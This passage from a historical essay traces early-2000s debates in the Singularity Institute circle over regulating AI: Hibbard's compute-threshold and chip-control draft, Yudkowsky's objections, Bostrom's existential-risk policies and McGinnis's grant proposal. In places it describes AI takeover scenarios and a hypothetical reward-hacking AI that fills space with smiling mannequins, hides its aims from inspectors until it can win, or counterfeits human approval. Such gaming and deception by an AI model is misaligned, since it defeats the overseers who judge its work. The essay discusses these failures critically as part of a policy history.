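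Yudkowsky thought that relinquishment appealed to people because they want to run from a threat rather than choose the smallest risk. Some people, he wrote, would rather take a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk of extinction, and a 5 per cent chance of facing none, than face a 20 per cent risk for certain. The first choice carries a total risk of about 86 per cent. He believed that a ban on AI was a choice of this kind, because it would hide all projects from public view, stop academics from spreading the theory of Friendliness, and leave the lead to groups that cared less about safety. The comparison depends on the size of the two risks, which he did not estimate for AI.

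Yudkowsky recommended selective support, which meant helping the technology one wanted to come first. He argued that a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has enough votes, apart from its effect on public opinion, which he expected to be harmful. A gift to a research project helps immediately, and more supporters mean more help. His example was the institute, which had started its own Friendly AI project and was trying to persuade other projects to adopt the theory.

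The comparison leaves out that support strengthens careful projects without stopping careless ones. Support therefore works only if a careful project finishes first. Yudkowsky thought one could, because he expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth of the programmers' hours, which would leave careful projects at little disadvantage.

### Which explanations the arguments express

Some arguments in the plan and in *Creating Friendly AI* fit the five explanations for the circle's distance from government better than others. Several repeat Vinge's point about rivalry, which is not one of the five.

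| Yudkowsky's argument | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|
| The ablest researchers will lead, and they can best handle safety | Private technical solution |
| A committee would enforce plausible but wrong rules | Private technical solution |
| No court could verify that an AI is Friendly | Private technical solution |
| A bright idea does not justify power over others | Libertarian belief |
| No united humanity exists that could stop AI | Rivalry |
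| Cheaper computing brings AI within anyone's reach | Rivalry |
| Support helps without a threshold of political power | Smallness of the group |
| Once AI nears human level, the rest takes days | Hard takeoff |

The hard takeoff matters in the plan because it would let the institute finish before anyone could react, but Yudkowsky hardly used it in the policy chapter. He did not object that a law would come too late, and he expected laws to do most of their harm in the years before the takeoff. The table omits the state's lack of interest because he counted it as an advantage and hoped officials would go on ignoring superintelligence.

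Only one line supports the libertarian explanation, although Yudkowsky said in 2000 that he voted Libertarian. The objection to committees could also count as support, since More had similarly argued that experts could not run an economy. Yudkowsky distrusted power in general, and wrote that in his experience it was something "other people use to screw up your life". But someone who rejected libertarianism, such as a supporter of strict drug laws, could accept nearly everything he wrote about AI.

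Yudkowsky's hopes for the time after the singularity suggest that he did not object to government as such. He thought a Friendly AI would likely become what he called a Sysop, a single operating system for the solar system. People could live as they pleased within it, but it would stop anyone who tried to build a weapon or to create and torture a conscious being. He left it to the AI to decide whether to become a Sysop, and said that his programmers would have no right to make that decision. The Sysop would have more power than any state has ever had, but he trusted it because he believed that power corrupts only humans.

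## Bill Hibbard's proposal to regulate AI, 2003

On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard told the Singularity Institute that it was wrong to ignore politics. One month earlier, Brad Sherman had questioned experts in Congress about superhuman intelligence. Hibbard was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center in Madison and had written a book on superintelligent machines. He did not subscribe to the SL4 list when its members discussed his book in October 2002, and that month he asked Goertzel to forward his answer if it failed to appear there.

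### The critique of 9 May

In the 2001 policy chapter, Yudkowsky had argued that Congress would pass unworkable rules and that the most capable researchers would handle safety best. Hibbard (2003) replied in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. ("SIAI" stands for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.) He sent the critique to SL4 and to a second mailing list, for people who wanted to build general AI.

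Hibbard expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, and many of them to want AI to serve everyone. But the most powerful AIs would run on computers that cost $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on their desks, and only wealthy organisations could afford them. A company would give its AI the goal of making profits, and a government would give its AI the goal of political and military power. A researcher who refused to sell might still lose the work, as happened in the 1970s, when the US government seized research on cryptography and forbade the researchers to publish it. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could force these organisations to build AIs that protected everyone's interests. The movement would have to push elected governments to regulate AI, and an agency would have to monitor its development and enforce the rules. He compared this to the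 existing rules on cars, household chemicals and pollution.

Hibbard's argument treats governments both as owners of dangerous machines and as the public's protection against them. He relied on voters to keep governments that regulate these machines from acting like those that own them.

Hibbard's other objections concerned the institute's theory, but one was also political. The institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, and he thought that wealthy organisations would define them to suit themselves. An agency also could not have enforced guidelines that relied on undefined words.

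### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky responded to Hibbard's remark about trusting individuals by adding that one should not trust the good intentions and competence of governments either. He wrote that few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, and the problem was that somebody might do it by accident. He also wrote that there was "nothing to fight over" in the struggle Hibbard described over whose interests the machines would serve.

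He reasoned that moral views improve. The America of 1900 looked barbaric by the standards of 2003, and 2003 would probably look barbaric to people in the future. The makers of a Friendly AI should therefore not permanently fix in it the morality of one person or one civilisation. It should understand moral improvement as people do, and they should build it by a fair method that represents the whole species, so that nobody would gain or lose by controlling the details. Somebody who wanted an AI to serve himself would lack the understanding to build one properly, and could only destroy the world by brute-forcing the problem with enormous computing power. He therefore described people who fought over an AI's values as "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

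Much of this rests on a claim about character. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who knows how to give an AI some set of values also knows how to give it values that represent humanity. That may be true, but such a person still has to choose to do it. He assumed they would, because he believed nobody capable of learning so deep an art would use it for something "so small and mean". The history of physics gives little support for this belief, since brilliant people have built weapons for many kinds of government. He also thought a fair method would be relatively easy to find once a working theory existed. It might be harder if people disagree about whether to count future generations or animals.

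Yudkowsky then listed six premises that he thought Hibbard's politics were based on, and rejected all of them. Hibbard responded to them one at a time on 11 May.

| Premise that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term"; intelligence means grasping long-term effects |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Power depends on computing and on algorithms, and powerful organisations will learn the essential algorithms |
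| There will be no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI | He asked where this came from, since his book discussed how AIs would evolve |
| Giving an AI morality is easy | He never said so |
| Government workers can inspect a design and tell whether it is safe | The public expects the same of those who regulate nuclear power, though it will not be simple |
| The public and the builders have conflicting interests over an AI's design, and these matter more than the builders' greater competence | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for victory may kill many people |

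The most practical disagreement was over inspectors. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not produce guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves. Hibbard's comparison with nuclear power does not fully answer this objection, because a reactor inspector can rely on a settled theory of reactors, and nobody in 2003, including the institute, had a settled theory of safe AI. Without one, the case for letting a private team go ahead is as weak as the case for trusting an inspector.

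Durant Schoon defended the institute on 14 May. He thought the most skilled thinker should choose a new machine's values, and that at some point this would be the AI itself. If the AI's intelligence then rose too fast to control, he wrote, "No regulatory guidelines will be able to help us". Two days later, in a reply quoting most of Schoon's message, Hibbard answered that a mind can judge values only by other values, so somebody has to supply the ones it starts with. On 21 May, Samantha Atkins objected to Hibbard's faith in voters, writing that "the masses" did not deserve it because most Americans, she claimed, believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra.

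### How much time there would be

On 23 May, Goertzel tried to clarify the argument, and he thought its key point was the speed of takeoff. He considered regulation and careful peer review potentially relevant if AI arrived gradually, as Hibbard assumed, but thought much of what the institute said applied better to a hard takeoff. He expected a speed between the two, which he did not find reassuring.

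In a message of 26 May that quotes Goertzel, Hibbard accepted the description with a qualification. He agreed that intelligence would eventually increase very quickly, but he expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away and the singularity to come years or decades after them. His main reason was the grounding problem. A program cannot reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word "horse" to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses, and he thought no current research was making real progress on this. Even then, a machine would need a great deal of experience to turn intelligence into wisdom, as a human child needs decades.

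Hibbard saw three choices. Governments could prohibit AI, as Bill Joy wanted; allow it without regulation, as the institute and most of SL4 wanted; or allow it and regulate it. He thought prohibition was technically impossible because people would build outlaw AIs, and politically unlikely because voters would want the wealth. He thought leaving AI unregulated would almost certainly produce an unsafe one. He also thought it could not last, because people who already knew the dangers from science fiction would be frightened when machines began to surprise them. He wrote that they would no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power.

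Yudkowsky's supporters could object that rules would slow honest projects and let dishonest ones win. Hibbard replied that a dishonest project would also be slow, because it would have to hide its computers, staff and network connections, and that the government could fund a safe project larger than any rival. The federal budget was about $2.3 trillion a year, the defence budget $0.4 trillion, and world spending on information technology about $3 trillion. He could imagine a safe-AI project on that scale once the public saw intelligent machines and experts explained the danger. The risk of a nanotechnological war, which had made Yudkowsky anxious to avoid delay in 2000, worried him less. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, and thought regulating AI would add much less than that to the chance of a nanotechnological attack.

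In 2003, even Hibbard, the circle's clearest advocate of government action, did not want governments to regulate AI yet. He wrote that regulation would be "counter-productive" while there were many experiments and nothing close to real intelligence.

### The rule of 29 May

The same day, Yudkowsky gave Hibbard his standard challenge to proponents of AI regulation: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said no proponent had yet met the challenge.

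Three days later Hibbard sent a draft. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, law enforcement or security and that professionals would have to improve his ideas. His one-sentence rule would apply to every learning machine that performed at least N mathematical operations per second. He defined learning as a change over time in how a system responds to its inputs. Each machine would have to start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value, the thing that its learning process rewards. Human happiness would be the output of another program, which behavioural experts would train to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

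The limit, N, had to be high enough to leave ordinary computing alone and low enough to exclude intelligence much greater than human. Based on various experts' opinions, Hibbard guessed 10^15, a million billion. Weather models mostly do not learn, so they would be exempt at any size. Harmless learning programs above the limit could get exemptions case by case, subject to inspections of how their owners used them. Courts would settle disputes.

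Hibbard then described a strict and a looser way of enforcing this. Under the strict one, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit. He modelled this project on the Manhattan Project, with private contractors, competing designs, and enough money to attract talented designers who might otherwise join outlaw projects. The National Academies of engineering and science would oversee the review of every design. Under the looser one, the government would also license private projects and put inspectors inside their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying, so inspectors would not have to approve a design they could not understand.

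To find illegal projects, Hibbard wanted the police to watch computers and experts. Chips were everywhere, but only a few factories made them. The computer industry was already discussing the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance's plan to build security into hardware, which Hibbard opposed because companies could use it to enforce copyright. He proposed something similar for AI. Every chip above a certain power would detect when it was in a large cluster working on a tightly connected problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. The government could also keep the most powerful chips off the open market and sell them only to certified computer centres. The cutoff would be N divided by 1,000 or 10,000, which is 10^11 to 10^12 operations per second. He thought a chip at the top of this range was plenty for graphics and sound at home. To watch the experts, he counted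 on informers, bribes and feuds, since a project to build AI needs many staff and some of them would talk.

Treaties like those on certain weapons would forbid military use of learning machines above the limit. International bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, would coordinate regulation and inspection. These measures would all be temporary, because a safe superintelligence, once it existed, could guard against unsafe ones. Yudkowsky had hoped his Sysop would do much the same.

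Hibbard listed ways his plan might fail. Somebody might invent a technology that let anyone with $100 million build a machine a million billion times faster than his limit. Goertzel's project Novamente might reach human-level intelligence on only 10^11 operations per second. Or Saddam Hussein, whose government had fallen the month before, might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles with truckloads of $100 bills and hire geniuses to build an unsafe AI in Kazakhstan. By Sony's figure of 6.2 billion operations per second for each console, a million of them would have had about six times the computing power Hibbard's plan allowed, but only if they could be made to work as one machine.

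### The limit in today's terms

Hibbard's N is a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a rule applies. He set it at 10^15 operations per second, 25 times the speed of the fastest computer at the time, Japan's Earth Simulator. He thought machine intelligence would first appear in a facility like one he linked to, which ran at the Earth Simulator's speed of 4×10^13. IBM's Roadrunner reached 10^15 in 2008. By Nvidia's specifications, a single H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, reaches about the same speed, and its successor, the B200, is more than twice as fast. The chip figures count operations on 16-bit numbers, while supercomputer rankings use more precise 64-bit ones, and Hibbard did not say which he meant.

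Recent laws set thresholds for the total number of operations used to train a model, while Hibbard's limit was in operations per second. A machine running at his limit for a year would perform about 3×10^22 operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which would take a machine at Hibbard's limit over 300 years. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would take over 3,000 years. Reaching the European threshold in 90 days would require about 1,300 times his limit.

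Anyone who uses a modern AI chip for learning would therefore fall under Hibbard's rule, while the European and Californian thresholds affect only the largest developers. His rule was also much stricter, since these laws mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose information, and do not tell them what goal to give a machine. His separate limit on ordinary chips is more outdated, because Sony's PlayStation 5 performs about 10^13 operations per second, at least ten times the most he would have let shops sell.

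However, a limit on speed is easier to check than a limit on training. An inspector can determine a computer's speed from its hardware before anybody runs a program, but can learn the total computation in a training run only from the developer's records or from constant monitoring. Regulators could also have raised N as computers improved. Hibbard expected his draft to change, and his plan does not require N to stay at 10^15.

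### Tiny mannequins

Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half after the draft and attacked the goal it set for AI. Hibbard's response the next day quotes his objection that the happiness rule "gets satisfied by quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". An AI rewarded for the sight and sound of happy people can earn that reward by making people happy, by drugging them, or by filling space with tiny smiling figures, which are the most efficient source of smiles. The AI would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people or calculated that it could not win a fight with them, so inspectors would see nothing wrong until it was too late to act.

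Hibbard thought the objection described something too stupid to count as intelligent. In his view, an intelligent mind has a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term results of its actions. It would learn that happiness comes with family, food, freedom and friends, and that drug addiction goes with unhappiness. Babies start by loving their mothers for warmth, milk and smiles, and this love grows much richer. He loved hearing happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He added that the objection would defeat any concrete definition of values, and that this was why the institute left its own definitions vague.

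This does not answer the objection, because a better model of the world helps an AI predict what will happen but doesn't determine which outcome it wants. An AI could know that mannequins feel nothing and still prefer them if its training had rewarded smiles. Hibbard's love for his wife may have begun with simple pleasures, but evolution had already shaped his brain for living with other people, whereas a machine would have only what its designers gave it. Hibbard's complaint about vagueness was fair, though. Yudkowsky had conceded on 10 May that his own theory was incomplete, and that it would have to specify everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information and computations it could perform.

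Yudkowsky explained the point better three years later, in a message of 12 June 2006 that distinguished telling things apart from sorting them as one wishes. Suppose an AI learns from three examples of human smiles and twelve other pictures, mostly of dogs, cats and boats. It can easily tell a molecule-sized smiley face from a human smile. But the pictures do not settle whether the smiley face belongs with the smiles, because a rule that includes it fits all fifteen examples as well as one that excludes it. A larger computer does not help, because the missing information is about what the trainer meant. By 2006 Hibbard no longer wanted to fix in advance how the machine recognized happiness, and wanted it to keep learning this from people. Yudkowsky thought this did not solve the problem, since a machine can also counterfeit people's approval.

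A legislature that passed Hibbard's rule about goals would have written a technical mistake into law. Yudkowsky had predicted this in 2001, when he warned that politicians would enact whatever sounded plausible. He saw it as an argument against democracy as well as against Hibbard. He wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows" and that its known faults would prove fatal in a singularity.

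### The enforcement plan without the goal

Hibbard wrote the draft himself, so its mistake is weak evidence about Congress. The mistake is also no evidence against the rest of the plan. Without the sentence about happiness, the draft would still let the government limit who may build learning machines above a certain size, inspect their designs and control the chips. The government could then require some other goal, or refuse all permits until somebody had a convincing theory of safety.

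This part of the proposal answered an older objection from the institute. In a post of October 2000, Brian Atkins had asked how anyone could police AI research without watching "every line of code that every hacker on the planet types in". Hibbard's police would have watched a few chip factories and large computer centres instead. That would work only while dangerous AI needed large machines, a limit Hibbard recognised when he raised the possibility of Novamente running on 10^11 operations per second. Yudkowsky believed that cheaper computing would eventually let a single programmer build AI, and a lasting ban would then have to extend to private homes.

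Several parts of the proposal would have worked badly. Its definition of learning would have covered any large computer that updated a spam filter or a fraud detector, so it would have needed thousands of exemptions. Nobody had shown that a chip could tell a forbidden calculation from a permitted one. The strict version, which prohibited everyone except the government from building large learning machines, also fits poorly with Hibbard's remark three days earlier that outlaw AIs would make prohibition impossible. His answer was that the police only had to enforce the ban until the government's own project succeeded. That makes the plan a race, like the institute's, but with a state's budget and penalties for competitors. The project would also belong to a government, the kind of institution that, by his own account, gives its machines military goals.

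Still, Hibbard had met most of Yudkowsky's challenge. A rule that no one may assemble learning machines above a given size without a permit is specific, and a government can at least try to enforce it. Whether it would raise the chances of a safe singularity depends on what the permit requires. Yudkowsky came close to naming a rule himself when he told Hibbard that, if he were given to trying to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture, which was "invariably fatal". He evidently meant this as a jibe, but anyone who believed the architecture was fatal had a reason to want such a law and inspectors to enforce it. The treaty that Yudkowsky's institute drafted in 2025 also relies on controlling chips.

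### Takeoff and distrust of officials

The exchange fits the takeoff explanation better than anything earlier in the circle's history. Hibbard, who expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, asked for regulation. Schoon dismissed regulation because he feared a rapid ascent, and Goertzel saw that the question of regulation was tied to the question of takeoff speed. Yudkowsky nearly agreed, telling Hibbard that he was concerned with AIs that "go FOOM", his word for a hard takeoff. He was not worried about programs that had large social effects but could not improve themselves rapidly, and he said he might write off the disputes over them as "ordinary politics".

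But a slower takeoff would probably not have changed his mind. In a message of May 2001 he doubted that deliberately slowing the singularity would do much good, except to give the programmers more time to work with an AI of nearly human ability. His objections to ignorant officials and unverifiable designs would apply whether the takeoff lasted two days or twenty years. Max More and Robin Hanson had also expected gradual change in 1998, and neither had proposed a law. Hibbard expected a soft takeoff too, which made regulation look possible to him. He thought it necessary because, unlike More and Hanson, he saw "powerful people and institutions" as the main threat, which is a reason to want public control at any speed.

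Yudkowsky and Atkins objected that legislators and voters were ignorant, an argument that a supporter of government by experts could make as easily as a libertarian. Hibbard called it contempt for democracy and said it reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. None of his main opponents in these messages appealed to a right to be left alone.

### What became of the proposal

Hibbard's draft had no sponsor, as the smallness explanation predicts. He wrote it in three days without money or staff, so the circle's size did not prevent anyone from writing a rule. Size mattered afterwards, because the draft needed lawyers, chip engineers and a legislator, and SL4 could supply none of them. But nobody on the list seems to have suggested looking for them elsewhere. Sherman, who had just tried to reserve nanotechnology money for this kind of question, would have been an obvious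 person to write to.

People remembered the exchange for the smiling mannequins. In December 2005, a newcomer asked on Wikipedia's *Talk:Friendly artificial intelligence* why a machine able to cover the solar system with them could not tell them from living people. In 2006 Yudkowsky used an earlier version of Hibbard's happiness goal, from a 2001 paper, as an example of failure in a chapter for Bostrom's book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. After seeing the draft that June, Hibbard asked him to quote a later paper instead. Yudkowsky kept the old passage because it was clearer to outside readers, and offered a footnote. Hibbard went on arguing for public rules on his own. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a running list of his writings, records that in May 2023 *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* both rejected his article on transparency for AI on the Internet.

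Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) examined Yudkowsky's newer proposal for an AI that would work out what humanity would collectively want and act on it. The proposal still advised people not to fight over the design of AI, so Hibbard inferred that the institute meant to be first. He thought it would lose to Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Pentagon or the Japanese government, and that if it did win, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, whom the government had silenced when he tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard admitted that officials had since more or less given up suppressing cryptography.

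On 10 May 2006, Hibbard (2006) complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that no speaker at the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford that month, seemed likely to argue for regulation, and asked why the organisers had not invited James Hughes. A correspondent suggested that he submit questions. That afternoon he sent the organisers *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which asked whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and have it "take over the world before governments have time to react", and, if not, how anyone could enforce its design except through government.

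Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 had implied something close to yes. Under that plan, the institute would finish the AI in secret within days, and the AI might then stop anyone else from building something dangerous. In his 2003 messages to Hibbard, he no longer mentioned a secret final run, but the only way he offered to restrain a careless project was to persuade its researchers. No reply to the question seems to survive.

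Hibbard hoped that another speaker, Nick Bostrom, would address the regulation of intelligent machines at Stanford. Bostrom had warned clearly about existential threats from AI and had written about regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology, but Hibbard knew of nothing in which Bostrom called for regulating intelligent machines.

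## Nick Bostrom's path from transhumanism to policy, 2002–2018

Hibbard had read Bostrom correctly. By 2006 Bostrom had argued that states should control nanotechnology, by force if necessary, but he had not proposed any law on intelligent machines. He came from the same circle as Hibbard's opponents and had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. In August 1998 he posted *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), a set of answers about superintelligence, to the Extropians' list.

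Bostrom's first paper on the subject, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), was mostly about hardware. He estimated that human-level intelligence needs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, a range that includes the limit Hibbard later proposed. In one short section, he considered whether people would choose to build such machines. He thought they would, because every step brought profits or military advantages and nobody could point to a natural place to stop. He expected serious political opposition only when machines approached human level, and even then he doubted that people could agree on a ban and enforce it. Like Vinge, he did not consider milder measures.

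### International action and pre-emptive force

Four years later Bostrom wrote at length about what governments should do. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An early version of the paper contained the list of disasters that Yudkowsky cited in 2001. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total probability of such a disaster below 25 per cent, and he complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks.

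Bostrom had an economic reason for wanting states involved. Reducing existential risk is a global public good, because everybody benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the cost to others, and the world does too little. He wanted an international framework that would share the cost fairly, or at least ensure that somebody did the work.

He also saw why a treaty might fail. If most countries outlaw a destructive technology but a few unscrupulous ones keep developing it, nobody is safe. Paying the others to sign may not work either. If the treaty is worthless without every signature, the last country to sign can demand an enormous price, so each has a reason to hold out. Vinge had concluded from the same kind of rivalry that laws were useless, but Bostrom thought powerful states should be ready to compel the others. He titled this part of the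 paper "Retain a last-resort readiness for preemptive action".

His example was an assembler, a machine that builds objects atom by atom. He imagined a leading laboratory that had just made one, when designs for deadly self-copying robots were already on the Internet and no defence against them existed. Other laboratories would soon catch up. Bostrom wanted countries to limit the uses of assemblers temporarily, without banning them, and to monitor everyone who had one. Countries that refused would face pressure, then threats, then an attack. He argued that going ahead without adequate regulation was an act of aggression, because it endangered the world more than "firing off several nuclear missiles in random directions". The attack should use no more force than necessary, and the victors might owe compensation to the country's people, most of whom would be blameless. He wanted public debate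 on this in advance, since democracies find it hard to act before they have seen damage, and in this case the first damage might leave no chance to act afterwards.

Until then, no one in the circle had demanded so much from a state when writing about AI. Bostrom proposed milder measures against other disasters and matched them to each danger.

| Disaster, with its rank in Bostrom's list | What he proposed |
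|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (1) | Regulation and monitoring, with force against countries that refuse |
| Badly programmed superintelligence (4) | Nothing specific; he wanted superintelligence early |
| Engineered disease (5) | Vaccines, sensors, stockpiles and quarantine exercises |
| Physics experiments (8) | A public watchdog that could order advance reviews |
| Asteroid or comet impact (10) | More money for mapping nearby objects |

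The gap in the second row is hard to justify on Bostrom's own ranking. He thought a particle accelerator disaster was apparently impossible under current physics, yet he wanted an official body to examine risky experiments. He ranked a badly programmed superintelligence four places higher but suggested no such body for AI projects. His argument for pre-emption also seems to cover these projects, because a team that starts a dangerous superintelligence puts all other countries at risk without their consent.

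Bostrom treated AI differently because he saw it as protection. He recommended differential technological development, his term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that defend against the dangerous ones. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial value, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He considered superintelligence among the most valuable to have early because it could advise on policy and would quickly develop defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

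The idea resembles the selective support that Yudkowsky had recommended a year earlier, but Yudkowsky only wanted to help good projects. Bostrom also wanted to hold bad ones back, which requires someone with power over them. He listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it would make regulations easier to enforce, but he wanted citizens to be able to watch the agencies that watched them. He was also wary of state power. Two of the catastrophes he described were a world government that permanently stopped progress and a small group that used the first superintelligence to rule everyone.

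### Why he wanted superintelligence early

The next year, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) considered how designers should choose a superintelligence's goals and said almost nothing about the state. He thought that a hard takeoff was possible and that the first superintelligence might defeat any attempt to stop it. In his view, the best protection was to give it friendly goals at the start, since a machine that wants people to do well will not willingly become one that doesn't. He warned that its makers might build it to serve only themselves, but he suggested no way for anyone else to prevent this.

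His closing advice was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". To illustrate the reasoning, suppose nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent chance of extinction and superintelligence 30 per cent, and that a successful superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 30 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive both, and the risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 per cent. But if researchers use the extra time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 10 per cent, the total risk of the slower order falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 per cent, and waiting is slightly safer. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on how much safety research a delay would allow, which he did not discuss.

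Transhumanism gave Bostrom another reason for speed. In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), he noted that 150,000 people die every day without access to technologies that might have saved them, and he wanted to move as fast as possible, other things being equal. But he called global security the project's "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement", and he supported international cooperation, stronger action against the spread of weapons, and better detection of secret weapons programmes. He was much more wary of letting the state decide how people could alter their own bodies, and cited eugenics and Soviet totalitarianism as warnings.

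### The Future of Humanity Institute

James Martin, who had made a fortune from computing books and businesses, was planning to give money to Oxford for research on the future. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom heard about this through the philosopher Julian Savulescu and made his case to the university's fundraisers. The institute's members told a story that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner. *the misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, reports that Bostrom talked about existential risk and transhumanism, and that Martin was "blown away". In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for the Future of Humanity Institute.

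The best account of the institute's work is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005–2024* (Sandberg, 2024), though Anders Sandberg warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased. He had commented on Vinge's paper in 1998 and later joined Bostrom at Oxford. The institute's parent, the James Martin 21st Century School, gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, a little under £200,000 a year. In its first years, the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The school pressed its researchers to answer the "so what?" question, meaning how their work could change anything, and offered to support their contacts with policymakers.

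Early on, however, the institute had to choose projects that could get grants. From 2006 to 2008, the European Union funded its first large project, on the ethics of improving human mental abilities. In November 2006 the institute also started Overcoming Bias, the blog on which Yudkowsky and Hanson later debated the speed of takeoff. Yudkowsky spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where AI was one topic among several. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey in 2011 and 2012 to work on technical AI safety. It did not yet employ anyone to study how governments should handle AI.

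### McGinnis and government money for safe AI

By then John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University who was outside the circle, had proposed a role for the state. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he argued that the United States should fund research on friendly AI and should neither ban AI nor regulate it heavily. He remarked that legal scholars had written little about AI, and the article he singled out asked whether a machine could serve as a trustee.

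McGinnis thought machines with general human abilities were plausible. He expected computers to match the brain's hardware between 2025 and 2030, or by mid-century at the latest, and he thought such machines would soon surpass people. He then argued that a ban would fail. A country that gave up AI would lose military power to countries that did not, and he thought the whole world would suffer if the United States did so. A treaty would also need verification, which had proved hard for nuclear weapons in Iran and North Korea. Verification would be harder still for AI, because a nuclear bomb requires large facilities, whereas AI research, he wrote, "can be done in a garage".

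He also rejected Bill Joy's idea of an oath for scientists. Many would refuse it because they did not share Joy's fears, governments would not let military researchers keep it, and private industry would pay people to break it. Even honest scientists could not keep it, because nobody knows in advance which discovery will lead to a dangerous machine.

McGinnis thought the danger was real but manageable. He believed that a machine would not seek power as evolved animals do, and that its most likely fault was indifference to people, which programmers could correct. But a government could not write rules for the programmers, because it did not know what a friendly AI would have to look like. That also made it hard to offer a prize, which needs a clear criterion for winning. He therefore proposed grants like those of the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. Panels of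 computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that promised both progress and safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked.

He also argued for spending public money on AI because new technologies were arriving faster than legislators could assess them. AI could help by analysing data and warning of dangers, so he thought governments had a special interest in speeding up its development.

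McGinnis's case is weakest if a few people with ordinary computers can build a superintelligence, because grants to careful researchers will not stop the careless ones. McGinnis answered that a friendly AI with a head start could help find ways to stop the others. That makes his programme a race, like Yudkowsky's, and a programme he wanted to keep "modest and inexpensive" at first might well lose. If AI instead needs large machines, public funding has a better chance of producing the leader, but inspectors can also find the machines, which weakens his objection to treaties.

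McGinnis relied heavily on *Creating Friendly AI* but noted where he disagreed with it. He read the Singularity Institute as wanting the government to stay out, while he thought friendly AI needed public support to get ahead of less friendly versions. His article shows that preferring a technical solution doesn't by itself rule out government action. The institute could have accepted every technical claim in its own book and still asked for federal grants. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a grant programme for the safety of learning systems, worth about $20 million and partly funded by a private charity.

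### A survey of proposed responses

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher who worked with MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected the existing proposals in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, which MIRI circulated in 2013 and a physics journal published in 2015. They sorted the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on machines, and designs that make machines safe from within. The actions by society included regulation, giving up the technology, and doing nothing. They supported calls to regulate but feared that AI's economic and military value would make rules hard to verify and could start an arms race.

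The proposals still lacked detail. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short summary of the debate, notes that several authors wanted regulation but were "vague on the details". In 2012 Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox suggested review boards like those for medical and social research. Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued the same year that governments might act only after a "Sputnik moment", a demonstration that convinced politicians and the public, and that human-level AI might then arrive before diplomats finished negotiating. Matthew Scherer thought in 2015 that regulation could work because large companies and government bodies had come to dominate the research. The summary omits Hibbard's much more detailed 2003 draft.

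### What "Superintelligence" says about states

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and became a bestseller. Brundage (2015) praised Bostrom for raising the standard of the debate and observed that the subject had until then appeared mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. Most of the book concerns how a superintelligence might arise and how its makers might control it, but Bostrom now gave states a large role.

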